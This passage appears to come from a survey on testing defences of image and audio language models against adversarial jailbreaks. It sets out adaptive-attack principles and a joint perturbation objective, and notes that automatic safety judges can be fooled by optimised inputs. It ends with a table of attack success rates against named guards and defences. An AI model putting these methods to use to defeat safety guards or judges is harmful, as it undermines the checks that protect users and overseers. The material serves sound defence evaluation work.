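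1. The tester fixes one configuration and uses it for both attacks and ordinary tasks.
2. The attacker recomputes the attack through the whole system, including any filter, guard or change to activations.
3. If the defence is random, the attacker averages over its randomness, and the tester scores the result on fresh draws.
4. The attacker may change every type of input the system accepts, separately and together.
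5. The attacker has enough computing time, and success has stopped rising by the end.
6. People read a sample of the answers to check that those counted as safe make sense.

Testing safety and usability in the same configuration shows whether a defence can provide both at once. SPIRIT's patching tests did not do this, because they used clean recordings to measure safety and denoised ones to measure usability.

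For several types of input, Jain and colleagues give each its own perturbation and budget. In the notation of the earlier sections, the attacker solves:

maximise L(x₁ + δ₁, …, xₙ + δₙ, y) over δ₁ … δₙ, subject to ‖δᵢ‖ ≤ εᵢ for every input i

An attack on a single input is a joint attack with every other input's budget set to zero, so an ideal attacker who can change every input does at least as well as one who can change only the picture or only the sound. Testing each input separately can miss a combination that works, but a real search over all inputs together can also miss attacks that work, so both kinds of test are useful.

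To imitate an attacker without access to the system, testers can compute perturbations on several public encoders at once, which is a more demanding test of transfer than using a single encoder. Malik and colleagues did this with five image networks at a budget of 16/255. On 100 pictures, LLaVA with either AdvXLCLIP encoder named the main object correctly 10% to 12% more often than with the closest robust alternatives.

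Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure if a fixed amount of ordinary hardware, such as a cluster of GPUs running for a day, can defeat it. They also recommend human testers who know the details of the defence, because people found successful attacks that automated search missed. Even a thorough test can't prove that no attack exists.

Testing a defence on attacks it wasn't trained on is useful even when those attacks don't adapt to it, because it can reveal whether the defence has merely learned the style of its training attacks. *AEGIS* (2026) describes a defence for audio models that relies on the model's internal signals. In one test, the paper trains the defence on two collections of jailbreak recordings and tests it on a third. It also measures refusals on a spoken version of XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, and reports the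 change from the undefended model. But the jailbreak recordings were fixed in advance, so they don't show how well the defence would withstand an attacker who adapts to it.

Automatic judges also need checking. BlueSuffix used GPT-4o both to reward the hint writer during training and to score the final answers. The hint writer could have learned to write hints that lead to answers GPT-4o rates as safe, whether or not a person would agree. Nasr and colleagues checked their successful attacks by hand because automatic judges are models that an optimised input can fool.

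Small tests can also miss attacks that rarely succeed. If an attack works 3% of the time, 100 independent trials will all fail about one time in 20. But an attacker who can make 100 attempts at that rate has about a 95% chance of succeeding at least once, so a result of zero out of 100 doesn't rule out a serious weakness.

### The strongest attacker each defence has faced

The main kinds of defence have faced very different attackers. The table starts with those tested against attackers who had the most knowledge.

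| Defence | Strongest attacker in the tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Robust image encoders | Has the weights and recomputes the perturbation, in some tests for 10,000 steps | Partial protection, weaker at larger budgets |
| Adversarial training of the connector and language model | Has the defended model's weights, often with few steps | Refusals mostly hold; correct descriptions hold only partly |
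| Refusal examples with images (VLGuard) | Has the defended model's weights | ImgJP succeeds in 62% of attempts |
| Random noise on images | Has the weights and adapts fully | The gain disappears, though it survives averaging over the noise |
| Protective signal for speech (ALMGuard) | Includes the signal when computing the attack | About two-thirds of attacks succeed |
| Image guards | Has the guard's weights | Llama Guard 3 Vision misclassifies 70% of harmful content, up from 21% |
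| Audio guard and safety prompt | Can only query the system, with 20 tries | With varied voices, 44.1% succeed against the guard and 9.8% against the prompt |
| Activation patching in speech models | Computes the perturbation on the undefended model | At least 96% of attacks fail |
| Noisy copies and a vote (SmoothGuard) | Prepares the image without accounting for the defence | Success on LLaVA falls from 41.4% to 23.5% |
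| Steering towards refusal | Mostly fixed semantic attacks, with one weak perturbation test | Large gains on some models, small on others |
| Safety training on text or artificial embeddings | Mostly fixed semantic attacks | Strong on some test sets, weak when only the picture is harmful |

The percentages in the last column can't be used to rank the defences, because they come from different kinds of attack. Activation patching has one of the best results, but it was tested against an attacker who ignored it. Robust encoders look much weaker, though their scores come from attacks aimed directly at them. ALMGuard shows how much the attacker's approach can matter, since it stopped nearly all attempts at the same attack when the attacker ignored the signal.

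Nasr and colleagues find a similar divide among training methods. Training on a fixed set of attacks gives little protection against new ones, whereas computing fresh attacks during training has produced meaningful robustness, at least against the kinds of attack used. SafeMLLM did much better than VLGuard under ImgJP, which is consistent with this finding, although that attack was far shorter than the longest ones on robust encoders.
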